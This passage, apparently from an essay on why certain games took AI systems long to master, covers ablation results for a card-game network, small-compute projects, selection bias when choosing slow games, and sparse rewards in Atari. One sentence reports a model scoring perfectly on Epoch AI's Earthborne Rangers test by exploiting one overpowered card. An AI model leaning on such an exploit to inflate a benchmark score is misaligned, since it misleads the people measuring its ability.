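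They did test some other parts by removing them from a half-trained network and continuing its training:

- The network normally receives results calculated by the game's code, such as the damage a card will do after all modifiers. Without them, it won 49.0% of games, compared with 57.3% for an unchanged copy.
- Without labels for cards, relics and enemies, it won none of 1,000 games. It could still see numbers such as health, but it could no longer tell one card from another.
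- Without practice fights from saved positions, it won 58.1%, about the same as the unchanged copy.

Removing the labels resembles Dubey and colleagues' disguises, but the network had already learned to depend on the labels, so the test doesn't show whether it could have learned without them from the start. The result for practice fights is surprising because returning to saved positions helped so much in Go-Explore. But by this stage the network already reached the last act in most games, so it no longer had trouble getting to the places it needed to practise.

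AlphaDefect also weakens the case that slow games need a large lab. Four people wrote the paper, and training the networks for all six characters took 25 days, mostly on one graphics processor at a time. In *Amber Eye*, 8e9f describes an even smaller project for the original game, by a hobbyist who admits to not knowing much about deep learning. The program started with almost no knowledge of the rules and played 13.8 million games over about a month on one desktop computer. It then won 90 of 100 games at the hardest setting with one character. Both projects needed little computing power, but someone had to choose the game and build a program for it. This makes it more plausible that Angry Birds lacked attention more than money, although Angry Birds has no comparable simulator.

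### Choosing games because they were slow

Anyone who picks three games because they were slow and then looks for features they share will probably find some. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with difficulty and half of all games have it. The chance that three slow games all have it and three fast ones all lack it is (1/2)⁶, or one in 64. With six such features to check, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is

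$$1 - \left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^6 \approx 9\%.$$

The chance is higher if entries such as "some" and "partly" can count either way.

Researchers also choose games for their difficulty. To test learning from experience, Epoch AI wanted a game in which AI systems "start out weak", preferably an obscure one that models would not know from training. It chose the board game Earthborne Rangers. According to Epoch AI's list of Benjamin Ou's reports, leading models showed no improvement over 30 games in July 2026 and scored far below expert players. By October, GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card.

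The initial weakness resulted partly from how Epoch AI had chosen the game, so we can infer little from it about how models do on board games in general. The rapid change also shows that such an example can quickly go out of date. Epoch AI then made the test harder by banning the card, but is reasonably confident that the ban would not have affected older models' scores.

The standard set of 57 Atari games allows a fairer comparison than the three slow games, because researchers chose 50 of them at random from a longer list, about eight years before Agent57. Of the six games on which Agent57 took longest to pass the human baseline, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Private Eye rarely give useful rewards, and Skiing gives its whole reward at the end of a run. Differences in simulators or computing power can't explain that pattern, because the games run on the same kind of simulator and Agent57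 used the same settings for each. Montezuma's Revenge had also received more attention than most of the games on which programs passed the human baseline sooner. For programs that learn a game from nothing, sparse or delayed rewards are therefore a better-supported explanation for slow progress than any pattern found in the three slow games alone.
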